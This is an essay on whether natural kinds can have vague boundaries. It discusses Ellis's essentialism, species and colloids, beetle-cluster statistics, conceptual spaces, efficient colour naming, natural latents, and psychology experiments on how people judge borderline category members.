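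Locke accepted part of this picture. He granted that nature makes many things "very much alike", and he thought that people follow nature when they form ideas of substances. Nobody, he wrote, joins the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse, unless he wants to fill his head with chimeras. Locke insisted only that people make the boundaries. His view therefore leaves room for the kind of real similarities that Boyd relied on, though Locke doubted that anyone could discover what lay beneath them.

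An essentialist might ask which collection of animals a vague species is. Many slightly different collections include all the clear members, and picking one of them looks like a human choice. One answer comes from Katherine Hawley and Alexander Bird, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that a natural kind is a complex universal, a feature made up of simpler features that many things can share, and that some of these universals are vague. A supervaluationist can answer without vague universals. Every acceptable way of sharpening "tiger" includes all the clear tigers, so nobody has to choose one of these ways before studying what tigers have in common.

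### Species that shade into one another

Many critics think the argument rules out too much, because it implies that species aren't natural kinds. If interbreeding defines a species, as Ernst Mayr proposed, a new species can arise when part of a population stops breeding with the rest. In plants, a doubling of the chromosomes can cause this within a generation or two. More often it takes thousands of generations, during which crosses between the two groups become rarer or less fertile, and no generation is plainly a different species from its parents.

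Defining species by ancestry instead leaves the same problem. African and Asian elephants belong to separate branches of a family tree, but both branches descend from a single population, and it would be just as hard to say in which generation they separated.

Ring species show a similar gradation across space. *Ensatina* salamanders live in the mountains on both sides of California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed along each side, but where the two sides meet in the south, the salamanders seldom interbreed. The two southern forms behave like separate species, although a chain of intermediate populations connects them. Genetic studies suggest that some rings were broken in the past, so real cases may be less continuous than the textbook version.

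Rings also cause a problem separate from vagueness. If population A breeds with B, and B breeds with C, A may still not breed with C. But if A belongs to the same species as B, and B to the same species as C, then A and C must belong to the same species. Even somebody who knew exactly which populations interbreed would still have to choose between calling the whole ring one species and dividing it.

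If the argument from smooth transitions is sound, tigers are no more a natural kind than round and green things are. Many philosophers would therefore reject one of its premises, but Ellis accepts the result for species. The University of St Andrews handout gives two grounds: species are not categorically distinct, either among living populations or through time, and they lack distinctive essences because their members vary genetically. Ellis also denies that ecology, economics and sociology have natural kinds.

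This position is consistent, but it is hard to hold without rejecting many other kinds too. Magnus argues in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds* that a strict essentialist must hold that there are few or no natural kinds, perhaps only those of fundamental physics.

Even chemistry, Ellis's model science, has kinds with vague boundaries. A *colloid*, such as blood, paint or mayonnaise, is one material with small particles of another spread through it. The particles must be small enough that the random jostling of molecules keeps them from settling, but large enough to filter out if they are solid. Magnus notes that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry puts their size at "roughly between 1 nanometer and 1 micrometer". A mixture with smaller particles is a solution. Colloids and solutions differ in real ways, but there is no exact particle size at which one becomes the other.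 Helen Beebee and Nigel Sabbarton-Leary have used this example against Ellis.

Colloids also show that a kind can have necessary and sufficient conditions and still be vague, if those conditions include a vague term such as "small enough". The same may be true of a species whose essence is a certain ancestry, because it can be unclear when that line of ancestors began.

Ellis could exclude colloids too and keep the elements. He would still need a way to distinguish tigers from round and green things, but he already has one. The University of St Andrews handout says he regards species as clusters of genetically similar "microspecies", and it labels species "natural cluster kinds". Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, also treat species as clusters, but they keep the term "natural kind" for them and give up essences instead. To that extent, the disagreement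 is about the term "natural kind". According to Magnus, Khalidi is willing to let essentialists have the term because he wants to explain how scientific categories differ from arbitrary ones.

### When scientists sharpen a word

Scientists sometimes replace a vague term with a precise one. On the view that philosophers usually attribute to Kripke and Putnam, they are discovering what the word referred to all along, so "water" referred to H2O even before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Joseph LaPorte argues that earlier usage often leaves the matter open, and that scientists then settle it by decision. Magnus cites him as a defender of the view that our present use of "water" doesn't determine whether it would cover XYZ, the water-like liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, and that the answer would depend on how people happened to come across the liquid.

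The philosopher Mark Wilson has a similar example, about druids on an island who see an aeroplane for the first time. They call it a "metal bird". If they had first found it after it crashed, they might have called it a house, and then a "flying house" when they learned that it could fly. The druids who called it a bird might later insist that the word had always included such things. Wilson thinks they would be mistaken, because their earlier use of the word hadn't settled whether it applied to aeroplanes.

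LaPorte also discusses jade. Chinese carvers had used nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma, and the word for nephrite came to cover jadeite as well. Putnam assumed that Chinese speakers had not recognised that the two minerals were different. LaPorte thinks the real history resembles the Twin Earth story, except that the speakers did not react as Putnam's theory predicts.

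If LaPorte is right, people draw some of the sharp lines in science, as Ellis's second premise would lead us to expect, but it doesn't follow that they create the kinds. Magnus points out that on Twin Earth we would want three categories, one for H2O, one for XYZ and a wider one for both. He regards all three as natural, and people decide only which of them to call "water".

The reclassification of Pluto is a real case of the same sort. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, partly because it has not cleared other bodies from the region of its orbit. Each of the eight remaining planets has far more mass than anything else near its orbit, and Pluto does not. The astronomers could have chosen a different definition, but this difference would still exist.

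### Sharp boundaries without natural kinds

A sharp boundary is not enough to make a category natural either. "Weighs under one kilogram" has a sharper boundary than "tiger", but it applies to hummingbirds, paperbacks and single hydrogen atoms.

Ellis could reply that people chose the kilogram, so this boundary is not nature's. A better counterexample is the category "atoms of chlorine or gold". Every atom either belongs to it or does not, and no atom is halfway in. Nobody had to draw a line across a smooth transition. Yet there is no good reason to put the two elements together and leave out the rest. Ellis can exclude this category because he also requires an essence, but then it is the essence that excludes it. Sharpness and naturalness can therefore vary independently:

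| | Natural | Not natural |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp boundary** | Chlorine: every member has 17 protons, and no atom is a borderline case | Things that weigh under one kilogram: an exact limit, with little else in common |
| **Vague boundary** | Colloids: real differences from solutions, but no exact particle size where they begin | Round and green things: unclear limits, with little else in common |

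Essentialists like Ellis would move colloids to the right-hand column. To justify that, they would need a reason other than colloids' vague boundary, because the dispute is about whether natural kinds can have vague boundaries.

### What survives

The argument is partly right, in that a gap such as the one between chlorine and argon is good evidence that a division doesn't depend on us, because inquirers with quite different interests would find it in the same place. Where there is no gap, people need other evidence, such as properties that occur together in the clear cases.

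The argument also limits what people can claim to have discovered. If the transition is smooth, nobody can discover the exact point where one category ends, because no such point exists in the things themselves. For example, chemists can discover that colloids differ from solutions, but not that the difference begins at a particle size of exactly 1 nanometre.

Ellis's conclusion is most convincing for categories like the farmer's pastures, where people chose both the line and the parts. "Over 185 centimetres tall" is probably one of these. Adult heights don't form two clusters on either side of 185 centimetres, and somebody just above the line shares little with the other members that somebody just below it doesn't also share.

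To show that sandwiches are not a natural kind, someone would have to show that clear examples of sandwiches have too little in common. The sorites argument about crumbs of cheese doesn't show this, so it leaves open whether sandwiches are more like the hills or the pastures.

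## Measuring naturalness without drawing a line

Whether a category is more like a hill or a pasture depends on how its members are distributed, which can be measured without deciding where the category ends. The usual method is to treat each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property. A robin's position in that space depends on its weight, wingspan, breast colour, song pitch and so on. Objects with similar properties lie close together, so if robins are a hill, their points form a dense cloud with few other points around it.

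We can summarise a cloud like this by its centre and its spread. The centre is the average robin. The spread includes how far robins usually differ from the average and which differences go together. For example, heavier robins tend to have longer wings. This summary doesn't include an edge. A robin that has lost a leg is far from the centre on one dimension and close to it on the rest, so it is odd but clearly still in the cloud.

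### Two kinds of beetle

Suppose two equally common kinds of beetle live in a field and differ only in length. The lengths of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, so about two thirds of the beetles are within a millimetre of the average for their kind. The two averages are *d* millimetres apart. Somebody picks up a beetle, measures it, and wants to know how likely it is to belong to the longer kind.

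Let *x* be the beetle's length measured from the midpoint between the averages, so that the averages are at −*d*/2 and +*d*/2. The height of each bell curve at *x* is proportional to e raised to the power of minus half the squared distance from its centre. Dividing the height of the longer kind's curve by the height of the shorter kind's gives the odds that the beetle is of the longer kind. The squared terms cancel and leave

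odds = e^(*dx*), so chance of being the longer kind = 1 / (1 + e^(−*dx*)).

Call a beetle doubtful if this chance is between 10 and 90 per cent. The odds are then between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, so *dx* lies between −ln 9 and +ln 9, and ln 9 is about 2.2. The doubtful lengths therefore run from −2.2/*d* to +2.2/*d*. By symmetry, both kinds have the same share of doubtful beetles, which is

Φ(2.2/*d* − *d*/2) − Φ(−2.2/*d* − *d*/2),

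where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Distance between the averages (mm) | Share of doubtful beetles | Beetles at the midpoint, compared with the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 4 | 7% | 27% |
| 3 | 21% | 64% |
| 2 | 52% | No valley: a single hump |
| 1 | 95% | No valley: a single hump |

When the averages are 4 millimetres apart, about one beetle in fourteen is doubtful, but the two humps are obvious in a plot of the lengths. At 2 millimetres, the valley has just disappeared and most beetles are doubtful. Real clusters can therefore have some borderline cases, but the clusters disappear as the share of those cases grows. To argue from borderline cases that a category isn't natural, somebody would have to show that there are many of them, not just one awkward example.

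The limits of 10 and 90 per cent are arbitrary. With limits of 1 and 99 per cent, the doubtful share would be about 20 per cent instead of 7 when the averages are 4 millimetres apart, and about 90 per cent instead of 52 when they are 2 millimetres apart. With either set of limits, the share grows as the averages move closer.

The same model shows why the centre is a better summary than the edge. Two naturalists who disagree about the boundary might put it at opposite ends of the doubtful zone. When the averages are 4 millimetres apart, their lines are 1.1 millimetres apart, but the average length of the beetles above each line differs by only 0.27 millimetres. When the averages are 2 millimetres apart, the lines are 2.2 millimetres apart and the average length above each line differs by 1.27 millimetres, so the naturalists disagree about the typical long beetle as well as the doubtful ones.

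The boundary also depends on how common each kind is. The two kinds' average lengths are 4 millimetres apart. If the shorter kind became nine times as common as the longer, and the lengths within each kind stayed the same, the length at which a beetle is equally likely to be either kind would move 0.55 millimetres towards the longer kind's average.

Clusters can also be invisible on a single scale. Suppose the two kinds differ on four measurements, with averages two standard deviations apart on each. Suppose also that the four vary independently within each kind. Any one measurement shows a single hump and leaves 52 per cent of the beetles doubtful. But the distance between the two centres in four dimensions is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 standard deviations, so all four together leave only 7 per cent doubtful. Boyd's property clusters can work like this, with many properties that are weak evidence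 of membership individually but strong evidence together.

Each of the beetles belongs to one kind, and a DNA test could settle which, but no such hidden fact settles whether a hot dog is a sandwich. For categories like "sandwich", the calculation measures how strongly an object's properties favour one cluster over another, and "chance" is only a convenient name for that.

### Convex regions and nearest prototypes

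The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls spaces of this kind *conceptual spaces* and uses them to test naturalness. Under his test, a natural property must occupy a *convex* region, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in it. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not. His main example is colour, which has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. Anything between two shades of green is also green. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), his evidence for convexity is the way people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain and criticise the theory in *Conceptual spaces*.

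The test excludes Goodman's "grue". If we add a dimension for the date of first observation, a green thing first observed in 2000 and a blue thing first observed in 2100 are both grue. Nine tenths of the way from the first to the second is an almost completely blue thing first observed in 2090. Things first observed before 2099 must be green to be grue, so this one is not grue and the region is not convex.

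Convexity is only a necessary condition, and many poor categories meet it. "Weighs between 173 and 174 grams" is a convex stretch of a single scale. "Round and green things" probably passes too, since combining a convex region for shape with one for colour gives a convex region in the combined space. The test mainly rules out categories joined by "or", such as "cats or electrons". Igor Douven and Gärdenfors later added conditions, according to Scholz and Vosgerau. The categories must also strike a good balance between being informative and being few enough for a creature with limited memory to use.

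Convex regions are easy to construct from prototypes by making each prototype a point in the space and assigning every other point to the nearest one. The result is called a *Voronoi diagram*. The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a straight boundary halfway between the two. Each category is the overlap of several such sides, and it is convex because each side is convex and any overlap of convex regions is convex. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) adds that this gives typicality a geometrical meaning, since objects closer to the centre of their region are more typical.

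Using a Voronoi diagram has two problems. It assigns every point to some category, so if the only prototypes were a cheese sandwich and a taco, a bowl of ramen would have to be one or the other. It also doesn't let categories overlap, so a hot dog couldn't be both. *The Utility of Hedged Assertions in the Emergence of Shared Categorical Labels* (2016) describes an alternative in which each category has a prototype and a maximum distance from it, so the ramen can be neither and the hot dog can be both.

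The construction also assumes that distance counts equally for every category. Suppose that one kind of beetle varies little in length and another has the same average length but varies a lot. Beetles of medium length probably belong to the first kind, while very short and very long ones probably belong to the second. The second kind's region is therefore split in two and isn't convex, even though both kinds are good clusters. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that every argument for convexity relies on controversial assumptions. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) uses a weaker condition. Its regions consist of overlapping boxes with a common core, and membership fades with distance from the boxes.

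### Thick boundaries

The lines in a Voronoi diagram have no width, which seems wrong for colours, since some shades are neither clearly blue nor clearly green. To address this, Douven, Decock, Dietz and Paul Égré start by treating a prototype as a region rather than a point in *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach* (2013), because many shades are equally good examples of blue and none is the best.

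Suppose that, on a scale from blue to green, the best blues lie anywhere from 0 to 2 and the best greens anywhere from 8 to 10. We can draw a boundary halfway between one shade from each range. Picking 0 and 8 puts it at 4, and picking 2 and 10 puts it at 6. Every other pair puts it somewhere in between, so shades below 4 are always blue and shades above 6 are always green. Shades from 4 to 6 are borderline because their colour depends on the pair we pick, and this borderline range is as wide as each prototype region.

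Each pair of shades works like one of the supervaluationist's sharpenings, but here a rule generates the sharpenings from facts about good examples. Decock and Douven, in *What is Graded Membership?*, use the same framework to calculate degrees of membership. The degree to which a shade is blue is the proportion of pairs that put it on the blue side. If every pair in the example counts equally, a shade at 4.5 is blue to degree 0.875, one at 5 to degree 0.5, and one at 5.5 to degree 0.125. This partly answers the complaint that nothing could make a sentence true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63. But the borderline zone still has exact edges, at 4 and 6, which depend on exact edges for the best blues and greens. Those are no easier to find than the edge of blue itself.

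### Efficient names for colours

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argue that people can communicate better about colours with soft categories than with sharp ones.

In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener forms an idea of the colour from the word. A vocabulary has two features that pull against each other. Its *complexity* is the amount of information, in bits, that the words carry about what the speaker had in mind. Its *accuracy* is the amount of information that the words give the listener about the colour itself. A language with one colour word has no complexity and no accuracy, while a language with a word for every shade has as much as possible of both. An efficient language minimises

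complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is a number that says how much accuracy is worth.

For any finite β, the best vocabulary has soft edges. The speaker should choose each word with probability proportional to its frequency times e^(−β*D*), where *D* measures how badly the word would mislead the listener. Suppose "blue" and "green" are equally common and β is 1.1. For a turquoise chip, "blue" might have a *D* of 0.5 and "green" a *D* of 0.7, so the speaker should say "blue" about 55 per cent of the time and "green" about 45 per cent. For a clear blue chip, with values of 0.2 and 3.2, she should say "blue" about 96 per cent of the time. A strict rule for turquoise would add complexity, because the word would then indicate exactly which side of a line the chip was on. The listener would gain little from this, since chips just either side of the line look almost the same.

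Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and on similar data for American English. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* gives an average of 24 speakers per language. Every language was close to the theoretical limit, with β only slightly above 1. To check that the standard wasn't too easy to meet, the researchers made 39 variants of each language by rotating its colour categories around the circle of hues. The real language was more efficient than all its variants in 93 per cent of cases.

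In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) also compared their model with an earlier one that predicts sharp categories. They averaged scores over languages they had left out when fitting the model, with lower scores being better. The new model scored 0.18 on distance from the optimum, and the older one scored 0.70. On the difference between predicted and actual naming, the scores were 0.18 and 0.47. The two models did about equally well when the researchers kept only the most common name for each chip, which removes the soft edges, so the new model's advantage is in predicting how people disagree.

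The model also predicts that efficient languages will often leave large areas of colour without a consistent name. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes an extreme case, in which the average Hadza speaker named only 49 per cent of 23 coloured tiles and each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Even so, when a speaker gave a group of tiles the same name, the whole group fell within one of the colour categories common in other languages 74 per cent of the time.

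These results explain why useful categories have soft edges, but they are weaker evidence that colours are natural kinds. The chips in the survey are evenly spaced in hue and lightness, so they form no clusters that the names could match. The efficient divisions depend partly on human vision, since the model measures how different two colours look to people. They also depend on how often people need to mention each colour, which the researchers estimated from the naming data. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that neural networks playing a colour-discrimination game developed a similar balance of accuracy and complexity. They concluded that this efficiency comes from communicating with separate words rather than from human biology. An efficient vocabulary can therefore divide evenly spread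 items as well as clustered ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to household containers and animals, whose features are less evenly distributed than the colour chips.

### Natural latents

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two observers who think about the world differently can be sure of sharing a concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from *latent variables*, which are quantities that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what she does see. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

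- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, the things we observe tell us nothing more about one another.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent variable from any one of the things we observe.

Their standard example is two chunks of gas, some distance apart, in a container that has settled to an even temperature. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motions of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other, so temperature satisfies mediation. We can also measure the temperature in either chunk, so it satisfies redundancy.

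Suppose a second observer makes the same predictions about the two chunks but explains the same gas with different latent variables, which also satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that her variables must determine the temperature, though they may contain other information as well. Once she knows her variables, the chunks are independent, so her variables must determine whatever the chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, since either chunk reveals it.

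Redundancy is necessary as well as sufficient for guaranteed translation. The second observer could use a complete description of the first chunk as her latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. The first observer can then be sure of translating her own concept into that variable only if her concept can be determined from the first chunk. The same argument applies to the second chunk.

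The two conditions exclude different kinds of bad category. "Born on a Tuesday" fails redundancy, because nobody can tell from an animal's teeth or fur which day it was born. "Weighs under one kilogram" can pass redundancy if the observations are readings from two different scales, since we can tell from either reading whether something is under a kilogram. But it fails mediation, because once we know that something weighs less than a kilogram, we can still use one reading to predict the other almost exactly.

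Real cases seldom meet the conditions perfectly, so the theorems allow for error, measured in bits. In one of the paper's examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, mostly from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. These coins are borderline cases of "favours heads". They make up about 6 per cent of the range of possible biases and add only a small error.

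In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell applied the idea to clusters, using measurements of about 150 irises. The latent variable was each flower's cluster label. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The two runs produced nearly the same clusters, though no one had specified the boundaries.

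This test was easier to pass than it sounds. The program assumed that the four measurements vary independently within each cluster, so mediation held exactly in the model whether or not it holds for real irises. Both runs also used the same program and measurements, and the post acknowledges that its toy model assumes a shared choice of features.

### The choice of properties

That assumption is the main weakness of every method here. The results depend on which properties somebody decides to measure, and for some methods on how much each property counts.

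Suppose we compare dishes on their structure and on how people talk about them. A hot dog might be 1 unit from the typical sandwich in structure and 3 units in usage, and 2 units from the typical taco on each. The total distance is √10 ≈ 3.2 from the sandwich and √8 ≈ 2.8 from the taco, so the hot dog is a taco. If we double the structural distances, the totals become about 3.6 and 4.5, and the hot dog is a sandwich. In a conceptual space, people who dispute the criteria for a category are disagreeing about which dimensions to use and how to weight them, and the geometry does not settle that disagreement.

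The beetle calculation is less affected by this problem, because it measures the distance between clusters in standard deviations. Recording the lengths in inches changes the distance and the spread by the same factor, so 7 per cent of the beetles are still doubtful. Natural latents are even less sensitive to scale, because the result is the same however an observation is recorded, as long as the information is kept.

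The choice of properties is harder to avoid. Two clusters disappear if we leave out the properties on which they differ. Adding an irrelevant property, such as the day of the week each beetle was caught, doesn't bring the centres closer, but it can make the clusters harder to find in a small sample. A dishonest choice can also create clusters. If the only property is "born on a Tuesday", animals fall into two groups with no borderline cases. To guard against this, we can check whether the same groups appear when we use other properties, which is close to asking how projectible the category is. In the iris example, leaving out any one of the four measurements lost at most 0.18 of the 1.57 bits.

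Gärdenfors was aware of the problem and asked, in a passage that Scholz and Vosgerau quote, whether we could "pick [our] own conceptual space" and make our favourite properties natural. He answered that psychologists construct the spaces from people's judgements of similarity, and that evolution has adapted those judgements to the world. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that creatures can survive with mistaken ideas, and that human colour categories differ a good deal from the physical spectrum of light. They also object that fictional kinds such as orcs and wizards would probably pass his tests, since people find these concepts easy to use. They conclude that he is measuring how economical a concept is for the mind rather than whether it is natural.

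This objection is convincing against a test that looks only at concepts. It is weaker against methods that start from observed things, because there are no orcs to measure. A cluster of descriptions of orcs would show only that writers describe them in similar ways.

Harwood makes a broader objection in the post *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes the *natural abstraction hypothesis* that a wide variety of minds will come to use the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. Harwood argues that minds that agree do so almost entirely because they are similar to one another. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A system with unlimited memory may not need general concepts, since it can store a separate response for every situation.

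Harwood's most careful example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores points for a white rim around a black centre. If both have limited memory, the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre", although they see the same grid and can make the same moves. Harwood argues that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to saying that identical minds think alike.

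One commenter replied that capable minds can make up for differences in their senses. People cannot see radio waves, for example, but they discovered them and use the concept. The commenter accepted that different goals are a fair test, provided the goals require general abilities, and said that if minds with such goals failed to agree, that would count against the hypothesis. On this view, a mind can always do without a natural concept, either by working through every detail, which is correct but takes a great deal of work, or by using a concept that doesn't fit the world, which leads to mistakes. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural concepts, though a mind with narrow goals may need only a few.

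The pixel game is also unusual because each round starts from a random pattern, so knowing one pixel in the top half doesn't help predict the others. There is no cluster there for either player to discover, so it is unsurprising that their goals decide how they divide the grid. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same grid, where each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. The halves and the rim would then affect what happens, so a player would have a reason to learn them whatever its own goals were.

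Harwood's argument therefore works best where the world has little structure, as on an even slope, and less well for gold or tigers, where many different sets of measurements pick out the same groups. But even Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that observers agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. In the earlier post, Wentworth says he is usually willing to assume that different minds will agree about which things are near each other in space and time. That is plausible for chunks of gas but less obvious in general, since physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and the centre of mass depends on particles in many different places.

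## How people judge borderline cases

The methods described so far measure objects. Psychologists and linguists have also studied how people sort objects, by asking them to name each one, say whether it belongs to a category, or rate how typical it is. The results explain much of why disputes like the one over hot dogs are so hard to settle.

### Cups and bowls

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published an experiment in which people named drawings of containers that looked more or less like cups. As the containers became wider in proportion to their depth, fewer people called them cups and more called them bowls, but they did not all switch at the same width. People were also more likely to call a container a bowl if they imagined food in it than if they imagined coffee.

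Labov expressed his results as a formula. A round container is a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width is close enough to 1, and each cup-like feature widens the range of acceptable ratios. Suppose that a handle extends the range by 0.2 in each direction, and holding coffee extends it by another 0.2. A container 10 centimetres wide and 7 deep has a ratio of 0.7. If it has a handle and holds coffee, any ratio from 0.6 to 1.4 is acceptable, so it is a cup. If it holds mashed potato instead, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2, so it is not a cup.

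The formula sets an exact boundary, unlike the judgments of Labov's participants, but it shows how an oddly proportioned object can still count as a cup if it has a handle or holds a drink. Labov thought it self-defeating to try to make ordinary words more precise, because "the objects to which they must be applied shift with even greater rapidity" (quoted in *Word Meanings*).

### Asking the same question twice

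People who disagree about whether something is furniture may each have a settled boundary in a different place, or they may be unsure of their own. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and asked them again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers the second time. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, the students were not just being careless, because they changed 22 per cent of their answers about intermediate items but under 3 per cent of their answers about the best examples and the clear non-members.

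Still, someone answering by coin toss would change half of her answers. If every student had the same chance of giving her preferred answer each time, a 22 per cent rate of changed answers would mean that she gave it about seven times in eight. Or students may have had firm views about some intermediate items and guessed at others. Either way, they were unsure of their own boundaries and also disagreed with one another.

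The students had to answer yes or no, which may have forced them to guess. *Concepts in human adults* describes two studies in which Hampton and his students gave some people a third option, for cases they were not sure about. When asked again two weeks later, these people gave answers just as unstable as those of people who could say only yes or no. Hampton had expected them to put the same awkward items in the third group both times. People are apparently no better at saying where the doubtful cases begin than at saying where the category ends, so adding an "undecided" category does not remove the vagueness.

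Another possibility is that the questions gave people too little context. Hampton and Danièle Dubois tested this by giving one group an elaborate scenario for each borderline case and another group no scenario. The scenarios reduced neither disagreement nor changes of mind. This is compatible with Labov's result, because a context can move a boundary without sharpening it.

### Better and worse even numbers

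Typicality is not necessarily a measure of membership, even though people are unsure about membership when an item is moderately typical. People can consider a penguin a less typical bird than a robin without considering it less of a bird. In *What some concepts might not be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman tested whether typicality ratings show degrees of membership. They repeated one of Eleanor Rosch's rating experiments with everyday categories, such as sport and fruit, and with categories that seem to have exact definitions, such as odd number, even number and plane geometry figure. People rated some members as better examples than others in both kinds of category. Educated adults will say, for example, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

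The number 400 is not more even than 798, because both divide exactly by two. If people give graded ratings even to members of a category with a sharp boundary, then graded ratings of fruit do not show that being a fruit is a matter of degree. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) takes a similar example, grandmothers, from earlier research. White hair and a habit of baking cookies make a woman a more typical grandmother, but any woman whose child has a child is fully a grandmother.

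Contreras Kallens, Dale and Smaldino (2018), in *Cultural Evolution of Categorization*, read the number experiments differently, as evidence that membership can be ambiguous even for odd and even numbers. People do make mistakes about well-defined categories. For example, they are less likely to accept that a scalene triangle is a triangle than that an equilateral one is. But these categories still have clear boundaries, and a person who hesitates over whether 798 is even can divide it by two to find out. No similar test would settle whether bookends are furniture. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked about membership directly, so their results are better evidence of unclear membership than any typicality rating.

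### Similarity and a threshold

Typicality and membership could still have a common source. In Hampton's *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, a concept such as "sport" consists of a set of weighted properties and a threshold. Typicality depends on the total weight of the properties something has, and membership depends on whether that total passes the threshold.

Suppose somebody gives physical exertion a weight of 3, competition 2 and the need for training 2, and sets her threshold at 4.5. Tennis has all three properties and scores 7, so it is a sport and a typical one. Chess scores 4 and falls just short of the threshold. A second person might accept chess because he has a lower threshold, and a third because she gives competition a weight of 3. None of them needs to be aware of the numbers, and small day-to-day shifts in the weights or the threshold would be enough to change their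 minds about chess but not about tennis.

If this account is right, the proportion of people who accept an item should rise with its typicality and never fall. Hampton tested this on McCloskey and Glucksberg's figures for 482 items in 17 categories. After he corrected for differences between the lists, typicality accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how many people accepted an item. When he excluded items that nearly everybody accepted or nearly everybody rejected, it accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation among the remaining 324.

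Psychologists had used birds as an example of a well-defined concept, since people seldom disagree about what is a bird. Hampton found that birds fitted the same smooth curve as the other categories. People agreed because most of the items on the list were either very like a typical bird or very unlike one. A concept with no definition can therefore seem to have a sharp boundary if the things it covers are different enough from everything else.

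Hampton also found 36 items for which typicality predicted acceptance poorly. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than predicted, and more accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. To find out why, he asked 20 students in Chicago whether each item was clearly a member, only technically a member, technically not a member, or clearly not one. They also marked unfamiliar items and items merely associated with a category, as orange juice is with fruit. With this information added, his model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation among the borderline items. People seem to give appearance more weight when they judge how typical a whale is than when they decide whether it is a fish.

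Critics argue that this defence is too easy, because a theory whose weights can change from one task to another can fit almost any result. Hampton replies that the theory still rules some things out. If people decide by adding up weighted properties, some set of weights must put all the members above the threshold and everything else below it. He knew of no direct evidence that everyday categories break this rule.

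The theory also explains some answers that look illogical. In Hampton's studies, 54 per cent of people said that a lift is a vehicle, but 80 per cent of another group said that it is "a machine that is a vehicle". Anything that is a machine and a vehicle must be a vehicle, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. According to Hampton, the word "machine" draws attention to properties that lifts have, such as using energy to move things, and away from roads and rails. Similarly, 10 per cent of people called a mushroom a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit, but half of another group agreed that it was "either a fruit or a vegetable".

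### Animals, furniture and water

Essentialists would expect people to classify animals by their hidden nature, even if they classify furniture by similarity. Some evidence supports this. Charles Kalish asked people to imagine that George says an animal in the zoo is a possum and John says it is not. People tended to think that one of the two must be right, especially about biological categories. When Claire Simmons and Hampton repeated the study, people were also more likely to say that membership was all or nothing for biological categories than for artefacts. However, they were not very willing to defer to an expert who disagreed with them.

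In the exceptions that Hampton found, technical knowledge helped to explain people's answers about birds, fish and insects, but not about artefacts. For artefacts, it mattered whether the item fitted better in another category. People were reluctant to call a stove or a refrigerator furniture, probably because they thought of it as an appliance. If the same is true of hot dogs, some people may not count them as sandwiches because they already have a category of their own.

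Students who appealed to technical knowledge did not always agree. Some said that sharks, stingrays and seahorses were only technically fish, and others said that they were technically not fish. Both groups seem to have believed that there was a correct biological answer, without knowing what it was.

People also depart from the essentialist view when appearance and origin conflict. Hampton described an animal born to two zebras that, after growing up on an experimental diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked said it was really a zebra. In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Lance Rips described a bird that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. People judged it more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird, which suggested that membership does not depend on similarity. Hampton, Zachary Estes and Simmons repeated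 the experiment. Among students who judged both typicality and membership, 17 said the creature was still the same kind of thing and 12 said it was not. In another group, which judged only membership, 8 said it was and 19 said it was not. According to Hampton, the students may have reasoned that such a drastic change must have altered the creature's insides too. If so, they cared about its hidden nature but thought it could change after birth.

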